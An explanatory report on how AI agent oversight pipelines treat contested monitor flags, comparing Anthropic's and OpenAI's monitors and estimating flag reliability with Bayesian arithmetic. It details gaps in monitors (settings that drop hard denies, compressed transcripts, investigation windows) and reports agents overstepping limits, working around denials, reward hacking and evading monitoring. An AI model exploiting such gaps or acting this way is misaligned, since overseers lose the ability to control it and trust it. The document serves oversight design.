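# How oversight pipelines should treat disputed flags from automated AI safety monitors

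## What is a contested flag, and what is at stake in its status?

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as running commands, editing files or sending payments. Most agents join a large language model to an "action layer", as Passi and Singh explain in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026). The person usually gives only a goal, which the model turns into a plan, and the action layer carries out the plan through tools and connected services. An agent that misreads a request may delete files or send money by mistake, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer.

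Companies that deploy agents therefore also run monitors, which are automated checks on the agents' actions. A monitor is usually a language model, a classifier or a set of fixed rules. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes systems that track an agent's behaviour in real time, mark anomalies, and then halt the agent or call in a person. A flag is a monitor's output marking an action as possibly unsafe or unauthorised. An oversight pipeline consists of the agent, its monitors, the people who can step in and the rules connecting them.

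A flag becomes contested when the agent, its user, another monitor or a human reviewer gives a reason to doubt it. An agent that simply retries the same command has not contested the flag, because it has given no reason. Once a flag is contested, the pipeline has to assign it a status, which specifies what the flag is taken to establish and what would change that. Engineers have mostly settled this through their products' default settings. Logicians who study conclusions that new information can overturn, and lawyers who decide which side must prove what, have worked on much the same problem for far longer.

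### A request to clean up old branches

In version-control systems for code, such as Git, a branch is a named line of work. Programmers have local branches on their own machines and share remote branches with their team on a server. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of the monitor it built for its coding agent, describes a case from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic's grounds for blocking such a command are that the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches.

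Suppose that a monitor flags the command before it runs, and the agent answers that the user asked for it. This is partly true, since the user did ask for branches to be deleted and remote branches are branches. But it is unclear whether the user's casual phrase covered the shared server. Under Anthropic's configuration guide for the same monitor, that depends on how specific the request was. "Clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. By that test, the agent's answer does not justify the command, at least until the user says more.

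Part of the case for the flag is also open to doubt. According to *Remote Branches*, a chapter of Git's manual, deleting a remote branch only removes a pointer. The server generally keeps the data until its next garbage collection, so an accidental deletion is "often easy to recover". "Irreversible" is therefore too strong for the first hours or days. Recovery still depends on somebody noticing in time, though, and the colleague who owned the branch may not have been watching.

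The agent's wording is little help in working out the reason behind the command. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and go further than the user would approve, or it may misjudge how much the action affects. Hostile instructions planted in a file or web page may have hijacked it (prompt injection). Or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic tests for but had not seen in practice when it wrote the account. An agent could write "The user asked for it" in any of these situations.

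### Checking before the action and checking after

A monitor can prevent the deletion only if the pipeline makes the command wait. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), which describes a design for attaching monitors to agent software, uses the term "decision event" for a signal that is sent before an operation and holds the operation while the monitors respond. Software set up only to observe can detect a request before it runs but cannot stop it.

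Waiting for a check slows the agent, so some pipelines run the two in parallel. OpenAI's developer documentation recommends blocking checks where starting the agent would be too expensive or risky, and parallel checks where speed matters more than avoiding wasted work. A parallel check is risky for the branch deletion because the command may finish before the check does.

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards cannot prevent a problem, but it gives a fuller view of what the agent did. Passi and Singh describe a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent's averages fell within the permitted tolerance, and the researchers at first counted the run as a success. Only when they went back through the steps did they find that the agent had used one fly to stand in for the whole group, and that this fly's speeds happened to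 be close to the true average. Reviewing the steps can take a lot of work, however. In another case that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

Later review can also address authorisation directly. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic had a model regrade sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged. The model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action, which is what the agent and the monitor disagree about in the branch case.

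A late flag cannot undo the act. *SARC* (2026), a proposed architecture for governing agents, includes an auditor that runs after each action and before the next step, so it can prevent the following action but not the one just completed. If the monitor flags the branch deletion a minute too late, the pipeline can still stop a second batch of deletions and start recovering the first. But when a step is irreversible, a checkpoint after it "can only document the result", as Jarmak (2026) writes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a long technical review of how coding agents fail.

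### Who may challenge a flag

The agent is usually the first to object, because its action is the one blocked. Besides appealing to the user's request, it might say that it created the branches itself, or that nothing would be lost because their contents are already in the main code. It may well have checked these facts. But it also took the disputed action, and it can easily write a fluent justification. For this reason, Anthropic removes the agent's own prose from its monitor's input, so the reply about the user's request would never reach that monitor.

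Only the user can say what they meant. But "yes, the remote ones too" is both evidence about the original request and a new permission. If the user had the remote branches in mind all along, the agent read the request correctly. If the user only now decides that the remote branches can be deleted, the monitor was right to flag the command, although the command has since become acceptable. In either case, it is still unclear whether the user had the right to delete the branches.

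A second monitor may reach a different verdict on the same material, or it may have information the first one lacked, such as the date of the last change to each branch. In Anthropic's pipeline, for example, a fast filter tuned to err towards blocking flags a command, and a slower stage then reasons through the same transcript and can clear it.

Human reviewers can check things outside the transcript, for example by looking at the server or asking a colleague whether a branch is still in use. They may also conclude that the rule behind the flag makes no sense for their team. But they often see the flag last and know the least about what the agent was doing.

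These objections weaken the case for blocking in different ways. If the user confirms that the request covered remote branches, the pipeline has a positive reason to let the command run. If a reviewer discovers that the monitor never received the user's message, the flag loses its support, but nobody has shown that the deletion is safe. A pipeline that treats every successful objection as an all-clear will release some commands without a positive reason to allow them.

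### The truth of the flag, the interim action and the record

Such a dispute involves three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the flag is true, what the pipeline does before anyone knows, and what gets recorded. In the branch case, the flag is true if the deletion was dangerous or went beyond what the user had authorised. The pipeline has to allow or block the command before anyone has established that. Whatever happens, some log will hold an entry that people or programs may later rely on.

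In existing products, the same judgement can stop an action or leave it alone, depending on a setting. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, lets customers set each policy for their agents to active or log-only mode. The software evaluates both kinds of policy against the same request, but it only records log-only results in traces and metrics and doesn't use them to decide whether to allow the request.

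Pipelines also block some actions without judging them. According to Anthropic's guide, when its monitor returns no usable verdict, Claude Code denies the action and leaves the denial off the list of recent denials the user can review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a comparable monitor whose pipeline separates timeouts from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe. Unless the record gives the reason for a block, the block is weak evidence that the action was dangerous.

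The record matters because later decisions draw on it. Claude Code halts a session and turns to the human after three denials in a row or twenty in total, and a mistaken flag still moves the session towards that limit if nobody contests it. If the user now permits the branch deletion for the first time, an accurate entry would read "correct when raised, permission given since". Recording a "false alarm" would be inaccurate, and anyone who later adjusted the monitor based on such entries would make it more tolerant of vague requests.

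### Five statuses, from weakest to strongest

A flag can serve as a notice, a trigger for review, a temporary hold, a rebuttable presumption or a conclusive bar. The consequences of each depend on the flagged action as well as on the monitor. Partnership on AI ties the strength of controls to the stakes, to how easily the action can be reversed, and to how much the agent's design enables it to do. Inside Anthropic, an agent once attempted to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. A status that is strong enough for a flagged action on a stray local branch would have been recklessly weak for these actions.

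A **notice** records the flag in a log or a warning and lets the action proceed. For example, when a helper agent returns its work to the agent that commissioned it and the monitor flags something in the helper's history, Anthropic's pipeline attaches a warning to the results and passes them on. A wrong notice takes only a moment to read, but people stop reading notices if they get too many wrong ones. If the flag on the branch deletion is right, the branches are already gone, and the notice is useful only insofar as it helps someone recover them.

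If a flag is a trigger for review, a person or another system must re-examine the flagged action and reach a verdict, but the agent carries on in the meantime. Jarmak argues that a flag needs, among other things, a named owner, supporting evidence and an available verdict, and is otherwise "only a notification". A wrong flag uses up scarce reviewer time. If the flag is right, the agent may still build further work on the action before the reviewer rejects it. When the agent has deleted remote branches, the reviewer has a fair chance of stepping in soon enough, since the data usually survives for a while. When it has made a payment, the money may already be gone.

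A **temporary hold** makes the action wait while the flag is examined. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines such a step, "escalate", which suspends the agent until a higher authority responds. If the flag is wrong, the hold causes needless delay, and how much depends on what is stopped. Holding one command disrupts little, but Jarmak points out that a global stop lets a single ambiguous case block unrelated, low-risk work. If the flag is right, the delay gives the examiner a chance to prevent the harm, provided they decide correctly. A hold alone doesn't specify what happens if the examiner cannot decide or never replies, so in those cases the action stays blocked even though nobody decided to prohibit it.

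Under a **rebuttable presumption**, the pipeline treats the deletion as unauthorised until someone shows otherwise, so unresolved doubt keeps it blocked. The term comes from law, where such a conclusion stands unless contrary evidence displaces it. Anthropic's "soft deny" rules are similar in that they block an action unless the user gives a sufficiently specific instruction to allow it. When the flag is wrong, the user has to write one more sentence, and if the user is asleep the task may wait until morning. Often the agent can legitimately work around the block, for instance by deleting the local branches and listing the remote ones for the user to approve. Anthropic says a mistaken block usually results in "a single retry". *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use in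 which seven actions were denied; the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. When the flag is right, the presumption protects the branches even if nobody is there to defend the flag. The strength of that protection depends on what counts as a rebuttal. If the agent only has to state that the user asked for the deletion, the presumption is hardly stronger than a notice.

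A flag treated as a **conclusive bar** blocks the action whatever reasons the user gives. Anthropic's "hard deny" rules work this way, and by default they cover sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. This is the safest status when the flag is right, because a persuasive but mistaken reply can't lift the block. But the block also stays in place when the user proves that the flag is wrong. Anthropic explains that the user can then only switch out of the monitored mode or run the command by hand. Either way, the action escapes the check that the bar was supposed to guarantee, and a user who has often had to do this has good reason to leave the monitor off.

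## What happens today when a flag is challenged?

In current products, people mostly dispute a flag by having the agent retry the action with more information or authority. Who may do this, and how much it counts, differs between OpenAI's Auto-review, Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code, and the misalignment monitoring that OpenAI introduced with its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. OpenAI also has people investigate flags on the agents it runs internally, and the rules there are stricter.

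### Auto-review in Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where it can edit certain files and run commands without asking. It has to request approval to do anything outside the sandbox, such as contacting a website or changing a file elsewhere. When Auto-review is on, the request goes to a second agent (the reviewer) instead of a person. According to OpenAI, the reviewer gets a shortened transcript and the exact request, and it can look up missing facts with read-only checks, though it rarely does. Deleting remote branches requires network access, which the default sandbox blocks, so the command in the branch case would normally need a review.

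If the reviewer denies the command, the agent receives a rationale and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. It may continue only with "a materially safer alternative", and must otherwise stop and ask the user. An agent that thinks the reviewer was wrong therefore has to ask the user. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether models follow these rules. Each run began just after a denial in a simulated office task, and a model failed if it retried a similar command or tried to bypass the review. Astra never tried to bypass the review.

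In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Four of the denials led to safer routes and three led to questions to the user. On these figures, manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three, though the ratios depend on the task and on how the sandbox is set up.

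The snapshot doesn't show whether the seven denials were correct. An agent can often work around a mistaken denial as easily as a justified one, and once it has, nobody has much reason to check whether the denial was right. The four quiet recoveries are good for productivity, but they leave four flags unchecked.

In the current open-source version, Codex issues a warning and aborts the agent's turn, meaning its work on the user's latest message, after three consecutive denials or ten within the last 50 reviews. Any other outcome resets the count of consecutive denials, but the 50-review limit still catches an agent that mixes harmless requests with refused ones.

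The user can overrule a denial by typing "/approve" and picking one action from a list of up to ten recent denials. The approval covers one retry of that exact action in the same context. If the user approves the command that deletes the remote branches, and the agent then widens the pattern to catch two more branches, the approval doesn't cover the new command.

The retry goes through Auto-review again. Codex marks the action as approved by the user, and the reviewer treats this as strong evidence but can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users overrule that class of denial. A company can write its own policy for its staff, which takes precedence over any policy an individual user sets. The reviewer's ability to refuse protects the company when a user approves something hastily, but it also means that an action the user was right to approve can be denied twice.

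The reviewer's strictness can also depend on the model. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that on 5 August 2026 OpenAI released a version of Codex whose only change was "safer automatic-review defaults for cyber-capable models".

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans since August 2026, so many users are now subject to its procedure without having chosen it. Denials are fairly common. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one denial.

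When the monitor, which Anthropic calls the classifier, blocks an action, the agent learns of the denial and looks for another approach. In the original design, it also learned the reason. In most sessions, the reason is now the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", according to *Choose a permission mode* in Anthropic's current documentation. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that in those sessions the classifier now scores each action on an internal severity scale instead of writing an explanation. The on-screen notice also omits the command, so the user has to find it in the transcript and work out which rule it might have broken. Auto-review's written rationale gives someone challenging a block much more information.

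Anthropic's advice on mistaken denials depends on what the classifier was missing. If the agent needs a destination throughout a task, such as a company's package registry, the user should add it to the list of trusted infrastructure. If a command should run without review from now on, the user can write an allow rule. For a one-off action, the user can state their intention in the next message and let the agent retry. The user can also mark an action for retry in the "Recently denied" list.

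In the branch case, the built-in rule treats deleting remote branches as a soft deny, and the user's message has to name "the destructive operation and its target". By that wording, "delete old-login and old-search from the server" would be enough, because it specifies what the original request left unclear, but "yes, go ahead" would not.

In a few cases the agent can answer a flag by itself. Since version 2.1.205, the classifier has blocked certain forced deletions when the command refers to the target by a variable whose value the classifier cannot see. The user can clear the block by naming the path, and the agent can clear it by rerunning the command with the path written out. The classifier can then check the path against its other rules, so the agent doesn't have to persuade anyone that the deletion is safe.

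Anthropic is less willing to rely on the agent's view of what the user wants. If the user has said "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployments until the user lifts that condition in a later message, even if the agent judges that the review has happened. However, the classifier rereads such conditions from the transcript at each check, and Claude Code sometimes compresses a long transcript to save space. If this removes the user's message, the restriction can lapse without anybody disputing it. Anthropic recommends a permanent rule for any restriction that must be guaranteed to hold.

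Once a session reaches the limit of three denials in a row or 20 in total, the user can resume auto mode by approving the blocked action. Any allowed action resets the consecutive count, but the total keeps accumulating through the session until it reaches the limit. Users cannot change either threshold.

Anthropic has explained repeated denials in two ways. Its current documentation attributes them mostly to a classifier that lacks information about the user's infrastructure. It originally described the limit as a backstop against a compromised or overeager agent that keeps pushing for something the user would not want. The count alone can't show whether the monitor is poorly informed or the agent is misbehaving, which is a good reason to have someone look at the commands.

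In an unattended run, there may be no such person. Claude Code originally terminated such a run when it reached the limit. It now lets the agent keep working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. As a result, a few false alarms no longer ruin a long overnight job, but an agent that is actually testing its boundaries can also continue, with the classifier as the main obstacle.

Unattended runs also make some denials last longer. When the classifier refuses a connection to a network host, Claude Code reuses that verdict for later requests to the same host. In an interactive session, the refusal expires at the end of the turn. An unattended run has no such boundary, so a mistaken refusal at the start can block the host until the run ends, unless somebody changes the rules or the permission mode.

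### Hard denies

An allow rule or a specific request from the user can lift a soft deny, but neither can lift a hard deny. The built-in hard deny forbids data exfiltration (sending code or secrets outside). Organisations can add their own hard denies, and one of Anthropic's examples forbids sending a repository's contents to outside code-review services.

An incident at Anthropic shows why a company might want a hard deny. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, an agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode denied the attempt and asked the user what to do next. A user in a hurry might well have approved any route that worked, and a hard deny removes the option to approve while auto mode is on.

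However, a hard deny is absolute only as long as the settings keep it. If someone writes a new list of hard denies and leaves out the special entry that keeps Anthropic's built-in rules, the new list replaces the built-in one, and the rule against exfiltration disappears. Individual developers can't remove entries that their company has set centrally, but their own allow rules can override the company's soft denies. Anthropic warns that the combination is "not a hard policy boundary".

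Users can also avoid a hard deny by switching out of auto mode. Claude Code offers a stronger block, called a deny rule, which applies before the classifier sees the action and in every mode, even the one that skips permission prompts. But deny rules match patterns in tools and commands, whereas a hard deny is a description in ordinary language that the classifier interprets, which makes it better suited to recognising a forbidden transfer in an unexpected form. A company that wants a conclusive block probably needs both, and even then a user can run the command by hand outside Claude Code.

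### Misalignment monitoring in ChatGPT, Codex and the API

OpenAI's misalignment monitoring runs alongside the agent without holding up each action. It examines the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it has departed from the user's instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. When it detects a potentially serious problem, it can stop the whole conversation. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's developer documentation, says that a flag means the agent's actions need review, but that it "does not establish that the user violated a policy" or that the agent disobeyed.

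The user's options depend on whether the system has paused the chat or ended it. In a paused chat, the user can open "Review findings", read the explanation and compare it with the agent's recent actions and with what they wanted. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* advises users to leave the task stopped if they can't tell whether continuing is appropriate. If they believe the actions were safe and matched their instructions, they can let the chat continue where the product offers that option. The monitor stays on and may pause the chat again over another concern.

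A user in the branch case could therefore read the findings, confirm that the remote branches were meant to be deleted, and resume. The user decides without a second review like the one in Auto-review. But the monitor doesn't hold up the command, so the branches may already be gone. The user then decides only whether the agent may continue, and has to deal with the deletion separately.

A user whose chat is ended gets no such choice. Chats can end this way on mobile devices and for customers with "zero data retention", an arrangement that limits what OpenAI may keep of their data. The chat cannot resume and OpenAI cannot give a detailed explanation, so it recommends checking the work the agent has already done. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, attributes the missing explanations to OpenAI's privacy commitments, so customers with zero data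 retention are among those least able to contest a flag.

When the system stops a conversation running through the API, the interface developers use to build on OpenAI's models, that conversation cannot resume either, and the developer's software receives an error code. OpenAI tells developers to stop sending actions for that conversation, keep the relevant records, and show the available information to the person responsible for the task. Even if that person concludes that the agent did exactly what they had asked, the conversation stays stopped. OpenAI warns developers against retrying the blocked work automatically, but a person can still start again in a new conversation, without the context the agent had built up.

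A hard deny in Claude Code forbids a kind of action and lets the agent carry on with other work. OpenAI's monitor, oddly, ends the conversation without forbidding the action, so the agent could issue the same command in a new conversation. Ending the conversation is sensible if something in the agent's context led it astray, such as instructions planted in a file. But if the flag was wrong, the user loses the useful context along with the suspect part.

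Whether a flag can stop anything also depends on how the developer's software makes its requests. OpenAI's system can halt conversations in the newer Responses API when they use certain features that link one request to the next. Without these features, it still monitors the requests and can send alerts, but it can't join them into one history or pause them automatically. It doesn't cover the older Chat Completions API at all. The same deletion could therefore lead to a halted conversation, an alert or no response from this system.

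Organisations can have alerts sent to their own servers. The initial message contains only an identification number, which the organisation's software uses to fetch the alert. The alert's reason field may be empty; otherwise it holds a description of the category, not a full report. If the "request_paused" field is true, OpenAI has registered a block, but the agent may not have stopped, and nothing it did earlier has been reversed. Anyone disputing an alert has to reconstruct the events mostly from their own records, and may not know exactly what triggered the alert.

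OpenAI acknowledges that the system will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Its system card describes the thresholds as conservative, but says that the monitor may still miss misaligned behaviour and that harm can occur before it intervenes.

### Human investigation inside OpenAI

OpenAI applies a different procedure to agents that its own staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) described an early version in March. The monitor examined each session within 30 minutes of its end, gave suspicious cases a category and a severity level, and alerted people who could investigate. Over five months and tens of millions of sessions, about 1,000 conversations produced moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams. No real conversation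 triggered the highest level.

Many of the 1,000 alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff try to provoke bad behaviour. Here the monitor may describe the agent's behaviour correctly even though nobody has done anything unauthorised, so the investigators need to know the setting as well as what the agent did. Tarre doesn't report how many of the alerts the investigators upheld.

Investigating a flag can lead to a change in the agent's instructions as well as a verdict on the flag. In one case, an agent hit an "Access is denied" error and made several attempts to get around it. The flag correctly described the agent's behaviour, but OpenAI found that the wording of its own standing instructions had encouraged it, and revised them. Similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop.

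By August, OpenAI had added a deadline for resolving flags. It was tightening its safeguards after agents running one of its cybersecurity evaluations compromised another company's systems. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they can't "conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive", OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. SecurityWeek reported this as a requirement, which is slightly stronger than OpenAI's wording.

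Under this rule, the work stays stopped if the investigators remain unsure. Anyone who wants it to continue has to clear the flag, and the word "conclusively" sets a high bar. To resume a paused ChatGPT conversation, the user only has to believe that the agent acted safely and as instructed.

The internal rule has its own gap, however, because the activity can continue while the teams investigate. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system raising a concern, so if both stages take their full time, an hour may pass before the pause. The deadline also applies only to alerts of the highest priority, so it would not cover a serious incident that the system ranks too low. The system handles lower-priority alerts less urgently.

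Control designs for untrusted models likewise use a monitor's suspicion scores to choose which actions humans audit.

### Stated status and practical effect

Judged by the five statuses, several of these flags work differently from how their makers describe them. The difference is largest for ended conversations, where the user can't lift the flag even though it officially proves nothing.

| System and outcome | Stated status | Practical effect |
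|---|---|---|
| Auto-review: denial | Rebuttable presumption: the user may approve one retry | The reviewer can refuse again, so some classes of denial are a conclusive bar for the user |
| Claude Code: soft deny | Rebuttable presumption: a specific request clears it | Much the same if the user is present; close to a conclusive bar in an unattended run, where nobody can supply the request |
| Claude Code: hard deny | Conclusive bar | Conclusive only in auto mode and under the current settings; the user can leave the mode or run the command by hand |
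| Misalignment monitoring: paused chat | Trigger for review | Temporary hold on the conversation, which the user can lift; the flagged action may already be complete |
| Misalignment monitoring: ended chat or stopped API conversation | Trigger for review | Conclusive bar on continuing that conversation, but not on the same action in a new one |
| Misalignment monitoring: API request that the system cannot stop | Trigger for review | Notice, provided the organisation has set up alerts |
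| OpenAI's internal monitoring: highest-priority alert | Trigger for urgent review | Rebuttable presumption after 30 minutes; until then the activity can continue |

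## How much does a single flag prove?

The probability that a flagged action is dangerous depends on the monitor's recall, its false-positive rate and how common dangerous actions are. The last factor is easy to overlook because it describes the agent's work, not the monitor. When nearly everything an agent does is legitimate, even a monitor that rarely errs can raise more false flags than true ones.

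### From error rates to a probability

Let p be the prevalence, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Of all monitored actions, a share p × r are dangerous and flagged, and a share (1 − p) × f are legitimate and flagged. The probability that a flagged action is dangerous is therefore:

P(dangerous, given a flag) = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a flag should raise the probability that an action is dangerous. The calculation uses the monitor's error rates, which Anthropic published for Claude Code's auto mode in March 2026. The fast filter flagged 8.5% of legitimate actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The full pipeline, in which a slower stage re-examines whatever the filter flags, flagged 0.4% of legitimate actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones.

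Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 actions are dangerous. The fast filter catches about 93 of them but also flags about 8,490 legitimate actions, so only 1.1% of its flags are right. The full pipeline catches 83 and flags about 400 legitimate actions, so 17% of its flags are right. Other assumptions about prevalence give very different results:

| Assumed prevalence | Fast-filter flags that are right | Full-pipeline flags that are right |
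|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 68% |
| 1 in 10 | 55% | 96% |

A flag can be strong evidence even when it is probably wrong. It multiplies the odds of danger by r / f, which is about 11 for the fast filter and 208 for the full pipeline. But if the odds start at 1 to 999, a flag from the full pipeline raises them to only about 1 to 5.

Anthropic hasn't published the prevalence of dangerous actions in auto mode. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success, each in about 2% of sessions. Estimates like these need converting from a share of sessions to a share of actions. If 2% of sessions contained one dangerous action each and the average session had 50 actions, the prevalence would be 1 in 2,500 actions,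 and about 8% of full-pipeline flags would be correct.

Prevalence also changes when a company replaces the agent, and a flag against a better-behaved agent is less likely to be correct. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misalignment as its predecessor. If a new agent halved the prevalence from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the share of full-pipeline flags that are correct would fall from 17% to 9%, even with the same monitor.

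### How solid the auto mode figures are

Anthropic measured the two error rates on different data. The false-positive rate comes from 10,000 real actions in its employees' sessions, and the miss rate comes from only 52 real attempts by agents to take dangerous actions. An employee had denied each of those 52 actions or a later check had flagged it, so the set leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. Using both rates in one formula assumes that dangerous actions in ordinary traffic resemble the 52.

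The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. This uncertainty hardly changes how likely a flag is to be correct. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the share of correct flags stays between 15% and 18% across that range. The false-positive rate matters much more. If it were 0.8% instead of 0.4%, the share would drop to 9%.

Small false-positive rates are hard to measure because doing so requires very accurate labels. Auto mode's 0.4% amounts to about 40 blocked actions, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that they were legitimate. *MALT* (2025), a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows how large labelling error can be. METR presumed 8,229 of the transcripts were benign without reviewing them, and it estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong. On such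 data, a perfect monitor would seem to have a false-positive rate of 6%. METR therefore reports its monitors' results only on transcripts that people had reviewed.

In August 2026 Anthropic published new miss rates but no new false-positive rate. Auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands planted in a coding study, a miss rate of 11%. On synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. If the false-positive rate had stayed the same, the 11% miss rate would raise the share of correct flags from 17% to 18% at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000. But the strengthened classifier may also block more legitimate work, which could have lowered the share.

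Auto mode did far worse on deliberately ambiguous tasks. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with 253 actions, of which 142 exceeded the agent's authority. Auto mode blocked 27 of these and 22 of the 111 legitimate actions, for a miss rate of 81% and a false-positive rate of 20%. So 55% of the blocks were right, compared with the earlier 17%, but 56% of all the actions in the test exceeded the agent's authority. A blocked action was therefore no more likely to be a bad one than an action picked at random.

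The stress test matters for disputed flags because people are most likely to argue about ambiguous actions. Anyone who uses the prevalence of harm for one kind of action also needs the monitor's error rates for that kind. In the branch case, a reviewer might assume that perhaps 1 in 5 mass deletions after vague requests are harmful, since they often go wrong. Multiplying those odds by 208 would make the flag about 98% certain. But the factor of 208 relies on a false-positive rate of 0.4%, which Anthropic measured on everyday actions, most of them presumably easy to recognise as harmless. The rate is probably much higher among mass deletions after vague requests, so 98% is probably too high.

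### Holding an action and finding misconduct

Whether a probability of 17% is enough to hold an action depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let q be the probability that the flagged action is dangerous, C_hold the cost of stopping a legitimate action, and C_miss the cost of letting a dangerous one run. Holding the action has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_hold, and letting it run has an expected cost of q × C_miss. Holding is at least as good when q × C_miss ≥ (1 − q) × C_hold, which rearranges to:

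q ≥ C_hold / (C_hold + C_miss)

The formula assumes that correct decisions have no cost and that a hold prevents all of the harm. If a hold would prevent only part of the harm, C_miss should include only that part.

Suppose that a needless hold on the branch deletion delays the user by five minutes, while a wrongful deletion takes the team five hours to repair. A hold is then justified if the chance that the deletion is wrongful exceeds 5 / 305, or 1.6%. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, that chance is 17% after a full-pipeline flag, which easily justifies a hold, but 1.1% after a fast-filter flag, which falls just short.

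Out of 1,000 full-pipeline flags at that prevalence, about 172 would be right and 828 wrong. Holding all 1,000 actions is still worthwhile, because it would waste 69 hours of users' time, while letting them all run would require 860 hours of recovery work.

The threshold rises when a hold delays more work. If nobody is available until morning and the whole session has to wait, a needless hold may stall work for eight hours. The threshold is then 62%, so the 17% flag no longer justifies stopping the session. It may still justify holding only the flagged command while the agent continues with other tasks, since this keeps C_hold small.

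For very destructive actions, the threshold can fall to or below the prevalence. If a mistake would lose 5,000 minutes and a hold still takes five, the threshold is 0.1%, so at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 it would be reasonable to hold such actions even without a monitor. A monitor is then useful mainly for clearing actions. At auto mode's published rates, an action that the full pipeline lets through has only about a 0.02% chance of being dangerous.

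Recording a finding of misconduct carries different risks, because a false finding may lead a company to withdraw a useful agent, blame an employee or retrain a monitor on a wrong example. If the company considers a false finding nine times as bad as failing to record a true one, the same formula gives a threshold of 90%. Courts likewise require more proof for some conclusions than for others. The 17% flag and the 68% flag at a prevalence of 1 in 100 both fall well short of that threshold. A full-pipeline flag would reach 90% only if at least 1 action in 24 were dangerous. The same evidence can therefore justify holding the branch deletion without justifying a record that the agent misbehaved.

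Proving that an action is dangerous also doesn't prove misconduct, which depends on the agent's reasons. Deleting the remote branches would be dangerous whether the agent misread the request or ignored it, and auto mode's error rates cover only whether the action was dangerous.

### False alarms in tests of single monitors

Reward hacking means raising a task's score without doing the work it should measure. An honest failure can look similar, because an agent's mistakes may also make it appear to have achieved more than it has. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) tested whether monitors could tell the two apart. Agents in a sandbox had to match four orders to delivery records, and their visible score was the share of listed orders they had marked complete. They could inflate it by dropping unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without evidence. To label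 each run, Kezendirane replayed it, undid any manipulation in the final state and checked whether the score fell. Kezendirane fixed the study's criteria before any data existed.

The main comparison covers 14 runs with attempted manipulation, 35 honest failures and 9 honest successes, all by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. When the same model served as the monitor with one prompt, it caught 13 of the 14 attempts but also flagged 20 honest failures and 4 honest successes. With another prompt, it flagged no honest runs but caught only 4 attempts. Google's more capable Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 9 attempts and flagged one honest failure. Two fixed rules caught all 14 attempts and flagged one honest run, but they cover only the two tricks that Kezendirane wrote them for.

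In this sample, 9 of Gemini's 10 flags were right, compared with 13 of 37 from the small monitor with its more sensitive prompt. If only 1 run in 100 involved manipulation, then at the same error rates about 22% of Gemini's flags would be right, and 2% of the small monitor's. But Gemini's false-positive rate is estimated from a single false alarm in 44 honest runs, so the 22% could easily be 5% or 60%.

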